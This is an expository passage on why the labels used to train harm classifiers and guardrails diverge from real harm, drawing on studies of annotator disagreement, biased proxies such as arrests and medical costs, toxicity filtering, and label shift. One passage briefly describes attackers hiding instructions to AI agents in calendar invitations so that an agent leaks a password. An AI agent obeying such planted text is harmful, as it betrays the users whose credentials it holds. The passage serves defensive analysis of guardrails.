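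*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a worse result from three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies on eight factors, using a shared rubric. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Their ratings also differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, because each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy. Averaging the ratings would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

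Other clinicians have agreed more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians used a rubric for how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, and mostly agreed with one another. Low agreement therefore isn't inevitable even on this subject, though the narrower task may explain some of the difference.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and real differences of opinion

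Two annotators can disagree because one made a mistake, because the item is unclear, or because they have different values. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for separating these causes. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

- μ_j, the reading of the item that people share
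- δ_ij, a stable difference in how this annotator interprets this item
- β_j, the ambiguity or difficulty of the item for everyone
- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness or a habit of missing sarcasm
- σ_ijt, a momentary lapse, for example from tiredness

A single round of labels mixes slips, labels that annotators would regret on review, and labels they would still defend. Researchers can estimate how often annotators slip by having them label the same item twice, and can distinguish the labels they regret from those they still defend by having them review their own labels later.

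Chew and colleagues tried this on a dataset about language instead of harm. Four annotators had read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, and explained why. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the rest. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. So the annotators often disagreed about ambiguous pairs but stood by their answers.

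Chew and colleagues conclude that a model allowing several legitimate readings fits this task better than one assuming a single truth. The evidence is limited, because the study had only four annotators and the researchers identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. Two people may also agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut. Still, distinguishing the causes of disagreement is useful for harm labels, because each needs a different remedy. A developer can reduce lapses with shorter shifts and repeated labels, and reduce ambiguity by showing annotators more context. If people differ in their values, more labels will only measure the division more precisely, and the developer has to decide whose view to follow.

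### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if different annotators, or the same annotator on different days, give the same answer. It is valid if it matches what it is supposed to measure. The DICES annotators' collective verdict could be a valid measure of what they find unsafe without being a valid measure of actual harm. It could also differ from their informed judgment, which is what they would say if they knew all the relevant facts and had time to reflect.

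Adding annotators makes a majority verdict more reliable, but it can make it less valid. Suppose a command is dangerous and each annotator independently has the same chance of missing the danger:

| Chance that one annotator misses it | Chance that most of 5 miss it | Chance that most of 25 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

In the first row, a larger panel corrects individual mistakes. In the second, most people make the same mistake, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Larger panels would also agree with each other more often on this command. Two panels of 25 would give the same verdict 74% of the time, compared with 57% for two panels of 5. A developer who looked only at agreement would prefer the larger panels, even though they miss the danger more often.

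High reliability is still worth having, because if two annotators give opposite labels to the same item, at least one label must be wrong about whether a specified harm occurs. But agreement between annotators doesn't show that their label is correct.

### What detailed definitions can fix

A more detailed policy can raise agreement. Berlin and Swanda argue that the usual one or two sentences per category leave annotators to fill the gaps with intuition. They replaced these with long "constitutions" that set out required elements, decision rules and rulings on borderline cases. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. Because people struggle to keep that much detail in mind, Berlin and Swanda had language models apply the constitutions.

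To compare people with models, they gave the same constitutions to three human annotators and three models from different companies. All of them labelled harmful intent in 392 test conversations. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio failed to agree unanimously:

| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
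| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Some of the human annotators' errors were simple. They put a conversation in only one category when it belonged in several, or flagged a death threat with no identifiable target, even though the rules did not count such threats.

The longer documents also made models agree more with each other. When two models judged whether real ChatGPT conversations contained harassing content, their verdicts differed in 47 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and in 1.5 of every 1,000 with the constitution. The largest improvement for any pair of models was 57-fold. Most of the remaining disagreements came from conversations to which several clauses applied, where the verdict depended on how suspicious the reader was of the user.

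Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement as a sign of a gap in the constitution, and a person then decides how to fill it. This suits a company that wants to enforce one policy consistently, but once someone has ruled on a difference of values, the labels no longer show it. For example, the constitution doesn't count abusive fiction with no real target as harassment, and models can apply that exclusion almost unanimously whether or not such fiction hurts anyone.

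The choice of definition can also matter more than the consistency of the labels. The researchers had one model label conversations for non-violent crime under different definitions, including four that companies and industry groups had published. The labels differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. Even if each organisation refined its definition until all its annotators agreed, the definitions might still conflict.

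A judge applying a rule about harm can mark a helpful action as a violation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether chatbots followed their developers' published rules. One of OpenAI's rules told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it was wrong. The assistant had to give a disclaimer, suggest precautions and offer only generic advice. In one test, several chatbots explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked all of them as breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would prevent imminent harm, and that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose. An estimator trained on those verdicts would learn to treat life-saving instructions as a risk.

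A mistake like this is much easier to correct in a written policy than in the unwritten intuition of a team of annotators, who would need retraining. Anyone can read the faulty sentence, and rewriting it fixes every future label. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and in this case agreement among the judges gave no sign of it. The researchers recognised it because they knew what CPR does.

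## Evidence that harm labels and harm come apart

Annotators can agree with one another and all be wrong, so checking their labels against actual harm requires a separate record of the harm, which few datasets have. The best evidence comes from policing, social media and medicine, where researchers have compared labels with what they stand for or worked out how the two could differ. Some of these labels are human judgments and others are records of events, such as arrests or medical bills, so the evidence also matters for models trained to predict outcomes.

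### Label bias

A proxy is a recorded quantity that a developer uses in place of the one that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Label bias is a systematic difference between the two. Let Y be the true amount of harm in a case, L the recorded label, and x the features, meaning everything the estimator can see about the case. Then

L = Y + b(x) + noise

where b(x) is the average error in the labels of cases with features x, and the noise averages zero among those cases. If most annotators overlook a dangerous dose in a medical answer, b(x) is negative for answers of that kind. If most of them object to a crude joke that hurts nobody, it is positive.

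With enough examples, an estimator trained on L learns the average label for each x, which is the average harm plus b(x). More examples reduce the effect of noise but don't remove b(x). If b(x) is the same for every case, the estimator still ranks cases correctly, and a developer who knows b(x) can subtract it. If b(x) varies, some harmless cases can score higher than harmful ones. The usual test on held-out examples won't reveal this, because the test labels also include b(x).

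In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide building an estimator into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses a recorded quantity as a proxy for the real target. One of their examples of a proxy is annotators' toxicity ratings. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict the proxy. Accuracy on held-out data is evidence only about the prediction step.

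They also describe four problems that arise when past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a court learns whether a defendant gets arrested again before trial only if it releases the defendant, and a successful treatment prevents the bad outcome that a model was supposed to learn from. Annotators' labels don't have these problems, because rating a comment doesn't change the comment. Recorded outcomes are therefore not automatically less distorted than opinions.

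### How an extra feature can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when labels are biased, an extra feature can improve an estimator's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the outcome the label stands for. Developers often give an estimator all the information they have because they expect training to ignore whatever doesn't help. With biased labels, this can make the estimator less accurate about the actual outcome.

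Their main example is the risk scores that help American judges decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the data contain only arrests, and police catch a larger share of offenders in some neighbourhoods than in others. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are many more police. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, and the neighbourhood itself has little effect on it, that person is also less likely to commit another crime, though they may still be more likely to be arrested again.

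For a made-up illustration, take 200 people with identical arrest records, half from each kind of neighbourhood:

| | Heavily policed (100 people) | Lightly policed (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit another crime | 30 | 40 |
| Share of those whom police arrest | 80% | 30% |
| Arrested again | 24 | 12 |
| Score without neighbourhood | 18% | 18% |
| Score with neighbourhood | 24% | 12% |

An estimator trained on arrests without neighbourhood data gives everyone a score of 18%, the overall arrest rate. When neighbourhood is added, the scores match each group's arrest rate exactly, but the group that commits fewer crimes gets the higher score. If a judge detains the 100 people with the highest scores, 30 of them would have committed another crime. With the simpler estimator, everyone has the same score, so the judge can only pick 100 people at random, and on average 35 of them would have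 committed another crime.

The general result follows from a short calculation. Let D be the adjustment that the new feature makes to each person's score, here +6 points or −6 points. Adjustments average zero among people who look the same to the simpler estimator. The average squared error, measured against the truth Y, then changes by

average of D² − 2 × average of (D × Y)

The first term is the error added by adjusting the scores at all. The second is the error removed if the adjustments go in the same direction as the truth. In the example, the average of D² is 36 and the average of D × Y is −30, so the error rises by 36 + 60 = 96 squared percentage points.

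Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that an estimator with an extra feature is no more accurate than one without it if, among otherwise similar cases, its scores have no positive correlation with the truth. When the feature enters the estimate linearly, the estimator should omit it if its correlations with the proxy and with the truth have opposite signs, holding the other features fixed. The formula shows that a feature can reduce accuracy even when the signs match. Here the two scores differ by 12 points, so adding the neighbourhood reduces the error only if crime is more than 6 points more common in the heavily policed group. If the true gap were 3 points, the estimator would correctly identify the riskier group but lose accuracy by exaggerating the difference.

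This problem comes from b(x), not from random mistakes in the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that extra features never make the predictions worse if the label differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the features.

They then used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted future arrests from age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and the fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest records can't show which assumption is true, so this is evidence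 only that the problem could occur in real data.

The same thing could happen with harm labels. On many computers, "kill" is an ordinary command that stops a program. If annotators don't know this and flag commands containing the word, an estimator that relies on the word will match their labels better but predict damage worse. An engineer can delete a column from a table of arrests, but removing the word's influence from a language model is harder because the model takes the whole text as input.

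### A toxicity filter that made its users feel worse

The most direct test of a judgment-based score against a health outcome is the field experiment in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). American users of Facebook, X and Reddit installed a browser extension that scored posts and comments with Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective predicts the share of annotators who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that might make someone leave a discussion.

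The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups:

- 30% had the extension hide everything that scored above 0.33.
- 30% had the same filter plus a second one for language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human.
- 20% had the extension hide posts at random, at about the same rate as the toxicity filters.
- 20% had nothing hidden.

Hidden posts usually left no gap, because the posts below moved up. The recruitment material described a paid chance to improve one's social media experience and didn't mention filtering. Participants with the filter were no more likely than the others to report that their experience had changed. The filter worked as intended. By Perspective's scores, toxic posts made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered groups saw.

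Participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one for anxiety and one for depression, before the experiment and again after six weeks. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 completed the second survey and used the extension, and the results cover only these 664 people. The table compares both filtered groups with both comparison groups. A standard deviation measures how much scores normally vary from person to person.

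| Measure | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | +0.15 standard deviations |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | +0.7 points |
| Depression (rescaled to 0 to 27) | +1.0 point |
| Users with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations |

The filter that hid toxic posts made people's symptoms worse. The combined effect is about a third as large as the benefit that an earlier trial found from four weeks with a meditation app. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Symptoms in that group were 0.08 standard deviations lower than in the group with nothing hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The worsening therefore seems to come specifically from losing toxic posts. The result was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025. Symptoms were still higher after twelve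 weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

Because the groups were assigned at random, the 12.1-point rise measures a change in risk. It is also a lower bound on the counterfactual harm when the baseline is showing the posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think loneliness explains the result. An angry post from a friend is unpleasant to read, but it also shows what people in the reader's circle care about and are arguing over. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from personal acquaintances. It was close to zero for political independents and for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than friendships. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not assign friends or politics at random. The six-week loneliness figure comes from the second round only, and adding twelve-week answers from the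 first round reduces it to 0.21.

The experiment measured harm only to the people whose feeds the extension filtered, not to the people whom toxic posts insult or threaten, or to bystanders whom online hatred puts at risk of violence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that removing hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline, and they reject the idea that platforms should stop moderating. They put the filter's cost at about $158 per user but warn against subtracting it from those benefits. All participants used social media on desktop computers, and more than half of those who enrolled are missing from the results. Drop-out was no more common in the filtered groups, so it is less likely to have produced the effect.

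Perspective's annotators were asked whether comments were rude enough to drive people away, and their answers may have been right. But it would be a mistake to treat those answers as a forecast of harm to readers, because by that measure the posts they objected to were beneficial on average.

### Medical costs in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so they use commercial risk scores to choose patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, along with the patients' medical and insurance records. The tool is meant to find people with serious health needs, but its label is the total cost of a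 patient's care over the year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme.

The tool was about equally well calibrated for cost in both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

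The scores differed from need because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. In the measurement model, b(x) is lower for patients who face such barriers. The tool did not use race as an input, but that couldn't solve the problem, because an accurate forecast of spending will be low for anyone who gets too little care. In a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

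Human judgment did little to correct the scores. The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient who scored above the 55th percentile and gave them details from the patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

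To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
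| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their result about extra features on a synthetic copy of these data, which protects patients' privacy. They trained two models with cost as the label. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. Unlike the arrest example, this test did not rely on an invented true outcome.

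### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

An expert's opinion can be a biased label too. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, and the standard scale comes from decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might have a cause outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss painful damage.

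In 2021, researchers published a test of these two explanations. They trained a neural network to predict patients' reported knee pain from the X-ray alone, using data from 2,877 patients, and tested it on another 1,295. In the second group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for 43%.

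The network's only input was the image, which suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a physical cause in the knee. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, which is evidence that it wasn't simply detecting race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

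If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tried this, so whether those patients would benefit is unknown. The researchers couldn't identify what the network detects in the images. Its score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

The better target in this case is itself a human report, the patient's own account of knee pain. Nobody else can observe the pain directly, so that account is closer to the harm than a specialist's reading of an image. But patients have no special knowledge of whether the joint will fail in ten years.

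The health-cost case points the other way, because the faulty label there recorded real events rather than opinions about harm. Medical bills and arrests both depend on how institutions treat people. A developer who tries to predict outcomes by training on the most convenient record could end up with as much label bias as one who asks annotators.

### Replacing a bad label with a better one

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. When they told the tool's manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing,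 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* supports their conclusion with a different measure of group differences. Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the model predicted cost, but not when it predicted chronic conditions.

A defender of predicting human judgments can make the same reply. A developer can choose better-informed annotators, or show them what happened when a similar command ran, and the estimator still predicts a human judgment.

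This reply is strongest when somebody already has a better label, as the hospital did, but no court has a list of the crimes that police never discovered. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of cases if collecting it for all of them would cost too much. A group too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which features help. Where that is impossible, they recommend simulating the true outcomes under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for crime.

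Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a model against several proxies besides the one it was trained on. A child-welfare agency, for example, could use its records of foster placements and hospital visits. If the model predicts all of them well, the developer has some reason to trust the label, though the proxies may share a bias. They also describe a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which the developer asks what would still be worrying about a model that predicted the label perfectly. A perfect forecast of medical costs would still miss patients who need care but don't get it, and a perfect forecast of annotators' verdicts would miss whatever the annotators fail to notice. The test is easy to run, but it can only turn up problems that somebody thinks of, and few people would have guessed that a toxicity filter could make its users lonelier.

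A better label is usually still a proxy. A chronic condition appears in a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor seem healthier than they are. Counting conditions instead of money probably reduces the error but doesn't remove it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also found that among low-risk patients, the differences between racial groups remained significant whichever label the model predicted.

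For some harms, nobody can produce better labels for individual items than annotators do. The toxicity experiment measured the average effect of hiding many posts from each person over six weeks. It can't show which posts helped people and which harmed them, so a developer couldn't use it to relabel the posts and train a new classifier. Annotators can label each post, even if their labels don't track readers' health. The experiment is more useful for deciding what to do with a classifier's scores. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms put a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, let users set their own threshold, or filter posts from friends more lightly than posts from public figures. They haven't tested these options, but a platform could use the same method to test them, with annotators' labels to select posts and questionnaires to measure how readers fare.

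## What happens to each target when conditions change

A label that matches harm well when a developer collects it may match it badly a year later. Three kinds of change can cause this, and each needs a different remedy:

- Harmful items become rarer or more common but look the same as before. This is label shift.
- New kinds of item appear, such as commands for a tool that did not exist during training.
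- People change their standard and give a different verdict on the same item.

Label shift and new items can affect either target. A moving standard mainly affects the judgment target, because the definition of an outcome such as "the company loses data" stays the same once somebody has written it down.

### When harmful items become rarer

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what it does with 1,000 items:

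| | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful items flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless items flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |

The detector handles each kind of item exactly as well as before, but most of its alarms are now false.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. A clinic trains it when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and still uses it during an outbreak. The disease still looks the same on an X-ray, but an unclear image is now much more likely to show pneumonia. This is label shift, in which P(Y), the distribution of labels, changes while P(x | Y), the distribution of inputs given the label, stays the same.

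This assumption leads to a simple correction. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless). That fraction doesn't change under label shift, so

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the base-rate odds fall by a factor of 11, from 1/9 to 1/99. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the new odds are 1/11 and the score should be 1/12, or about 0.08. By the same rule, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01. An operator who blocks anything with more than a 2% chance of harm should now let the item that scored 0.1 through.

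To use the correction, the operator needs the new base rate, r. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate it without any new labels. The detector's alarm rate is

0.9r + 0.05(1 − r)

which is 13.5% when r is 10%. If the alarm rate drops to 5.85%, solving for r gives 1%. This works even with an inaccurate detector, as long as it flags harmful items at a different rate from harmless ones. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, names expectation-maximization as the other main approach. It starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

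When harm is rare, small errors in the detector's assumed accuracy can greatly distort the estimated base rate. If the detector flags 6% of harmless items instead of the assumed 5%, a true base rate of 1% produces an alarm rate of about 6.8%, and the formula then estimates the base rate at 2.2%.

A developer can check these figures for a judgment target by paying annotators to label a random sample of recent items. Checking them for an outcome target requires finding out whether harm followed, which may take years. A guardrail also removes some of the evidence about outcomes, because a blocked action can't do any damage. If the detector in the table blocks everything it flags, then at a base rate of 1% it lets through one harmful action and about 940 harmless ones. An operator who counted only the damage that occurred would estimate the base rate at about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

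### When the correction does not apply

Lipton and colleagues note that label shift suits problems where the label causes the model's inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but P(Y | x) stays the same, is a more natural assumption when the inputs cause the label.

A guardrail that forecasts damage from an agent's commands predicts an effect from its cause. If agents delete unchecked folders less often, damage becomes rarer, but each such deletion is as dangerous as before, so correcting for the lower rate of damage would make its score too low. The wording of a user's request, however, is partly an effect of the user's intent. If fewer users are malicious, an ambiguous request is less likely to come from one of them, and correcting for the lower rate of malice is appropriate.

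If a score of 0.5 means that half of annotators object to a crude joke, the score stays correct when such jokes become rarer, as long as annotators keep the same standard. A developer therefore needs to know why harmful labels became rarer before correcting any scores.

### Harms that nobody has seen before

The correction also fails if harmful items start to look different. Suppose 10% of items are still harmful, but a third of the harmful ones are of a new kind that the detector never flags. It now catches 60% of harmful items instead of 90%, and its alarm rate falls from 13.5% to 10.5%. The formula then gives a base rate of 6.5%, so the operator would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen by about a third.

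Annotators can miss a new harm for the same reason. Suppose attackers start hiding instructions to AI agents in calendar invitations. Most annotators have never heard of the trick, so they see an ordinary invitation and mark it safe. An outcome estimator has no records of the attack either until it has hurt somebody. It might still predict the danger from general knowledge, such as the fact that agents often obey text they read, but a well-informed annotator could reason the same way.

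The outcome target has a clearer advantage after the first attacks. Once an invitation has led an agent to leak a password, the record shows that the forecast was wrong, but annotators have no reason to change the label "safe" until somebody tells them what happened.

Telling a model annotator about a new danger may not be enough to change its verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave language models that judge safety extra information about the items, and most of the models kept their verdicts on a large majority of items. They changed their verdicts more often on novel prompts and on text with rarer words. Their verdicts may therefore be especially hard to correct when a new danger takes a familiar form, like the calendar invitation.

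### When people's standards move

People's idea of what is harmful can widen as harm becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 48 students to judge whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the scale fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. These students began to call faces threatening that they would earlier have called non-threatening, while students who saw a constant mix did not.

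Another of their studies is closer to harm labelling. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

The researchers tried to prevent the drift in a simpler task where people judged whether dots were blue or purple. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor asking them to be consistent stopped it. A $10 bonus for the most consistent participants reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

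Drift in annotators' standards can hide an improvement. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 100 are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. Annotators flag all the clear cases and 20% of the borderline ones, or 140 posts. A year later, only 10 posts are clearly harmful, but annotators flag all of those and 60% of the 200 borderline ones, or 130 posts. Clearly harmful posts have fallen by 90%, but flags have fallen by only 7%. An estimator trained on the new labels would give borderline posts three times their old score.

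Standards can also drift the other way. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge coloured dots, once with feedback on each answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue. With feedback, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue and missed some dots that were clearly blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

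Harm annotators rarely learn what happened after they labelled an item, so they are probably more prone to widening their definition of harm. But telling them about actual outcomes could make them miss rare harms instead. Specialists may be steadier, since Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners' judgments did not drift in either direction without feedback.

Later studies have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour effect in two experiments. In three experiments with faces, *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence* (McDonagh and Sweeny, 2025) found that people tended to see anger in unclear expressions, and that this bias did not differ whether 25% or 75% of the faces were angry. Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology studies, retested a finding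 that women who see more thin bodies become more likely to judge ambiguous ones overweight. The effect was not significant among 201 women, probably because the design included too few ambiguous bodies. The effect is well supported for colours and less certain for threats. For ethical judgments, the evidence is mainly the original study of 84 students.

### Whether model annotators drift

Developers often save money by asking a language model to label many items in one prompt, but its verdict on one item can depend on the others. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five small models rated 2,000 social media comments for harm in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the comments into new batches changed 13% to 16% of the verdicts. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, altered at most 4% to 7%. One model flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time and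 31% when it read them in batches. Among four larger models, reshuffling changed 8% to 15% of the verdicts.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results for batching. When labeling tweets in batches of up to 100, six of the eight models tested stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. Both findings can be true, because a model's errors can change while its accuracy stays the same.

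Neither study made harmful items gradually rarer, so neither shows whether language models widen their concepts as people do. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor ran that test on a much simpler neural network and found the opposite. When one category became rare, the network narrowed it, putting 39% of the rare category's items in the common category.

Replacing one model annotator with another can change the target, just as hiring a different team of annotators can. The change can be far larger than the effect of amending the written criterion. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), five language models applied the same criterion for prejudice to 301 pieces of generated text, and the share labeled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Amending the criterion moved no model's rate by more than 1.7 points, though the amendment concerned only how to treat text that was cut off. According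 to *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), models learn their own versions of concepts such as toxicity during training, and these can conflict with a user's definition. That is one possible reason the rates differed so much.

### Whether outcomes are more stable

One argument for outcome targets is that an action has the same effects even when opinions about it change. Deleting the only copy of a file destroys the file, whatever annotators think. An estimator that predicts P(H | do(a), x) should therefore stay accurate when standards change.

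This is true only if x includes everything relevant that might change. For example, the agent that deletes old folders without checking them does damage 10% of the time. If the company starts backing up 80% of its folders, whatever they contain, the risk of permanent loss falls to 2%. An estimator whose input shows whether a backup exists is right before and after the change. Without that information, it keeps predicting 10% until somebody retrains it.

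Adversaries and new technology cause similar problems. If a guardrail blocks commands that match a known attack, attackers will write commands that don't match it, so the features that used to indicate harm stop being useful. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw are dangerous until users install the fix, and mostly harmless afterwards. An annotator following an unchanged policy would label them the same way both before and after, so the judgment would be more stable than the outcome but wrong about the current danger.

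Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a widely used hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside tests, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hospitals differ in their patients and records, though the biology of sepsis varies little between them. Liu and colleagues add that introducing a predictor can change outcomes, because staff act on its predictions.

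The more an outcome estimator relies on how harm comes about, the more stable it is when conditions change. An estimator that relies on patterns in old records can go out of date as easily as annotators' labels.

### When to follow a changed standard

Levari and colleagues give examples of when a concept should stretch and when it should not. A relative standard makes sense for a shopper, who wants the best banana available and should start to count speckled ones as ripe if yellow ones become scarce. But a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault if violent crime becomes scarce, because "assault" is supposed to mean the same thing every year.

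A harm score can keep a fixed meaning even when an operator's priorities depend on what else needs review. If moderators have time to review 100 posts a day, they should look at milder posts as serious ones become rare. They can do this by lowering the threshold for review, without raising any post's score.

An estimator should follow a changed standard when people have learned something. If annotators start to flag a combination of drugs after doctors discover that it is dangerous, the new labels are closer to informed judgment. The estimator should also follow a changed standard when the harm depends on people's expectations. If people come to rely on an app to keep their location private, sharing it can harm them in a way that it didn't before. An outcome estimator with an old definition of harm would miss this new harm until its developer revised the definition.

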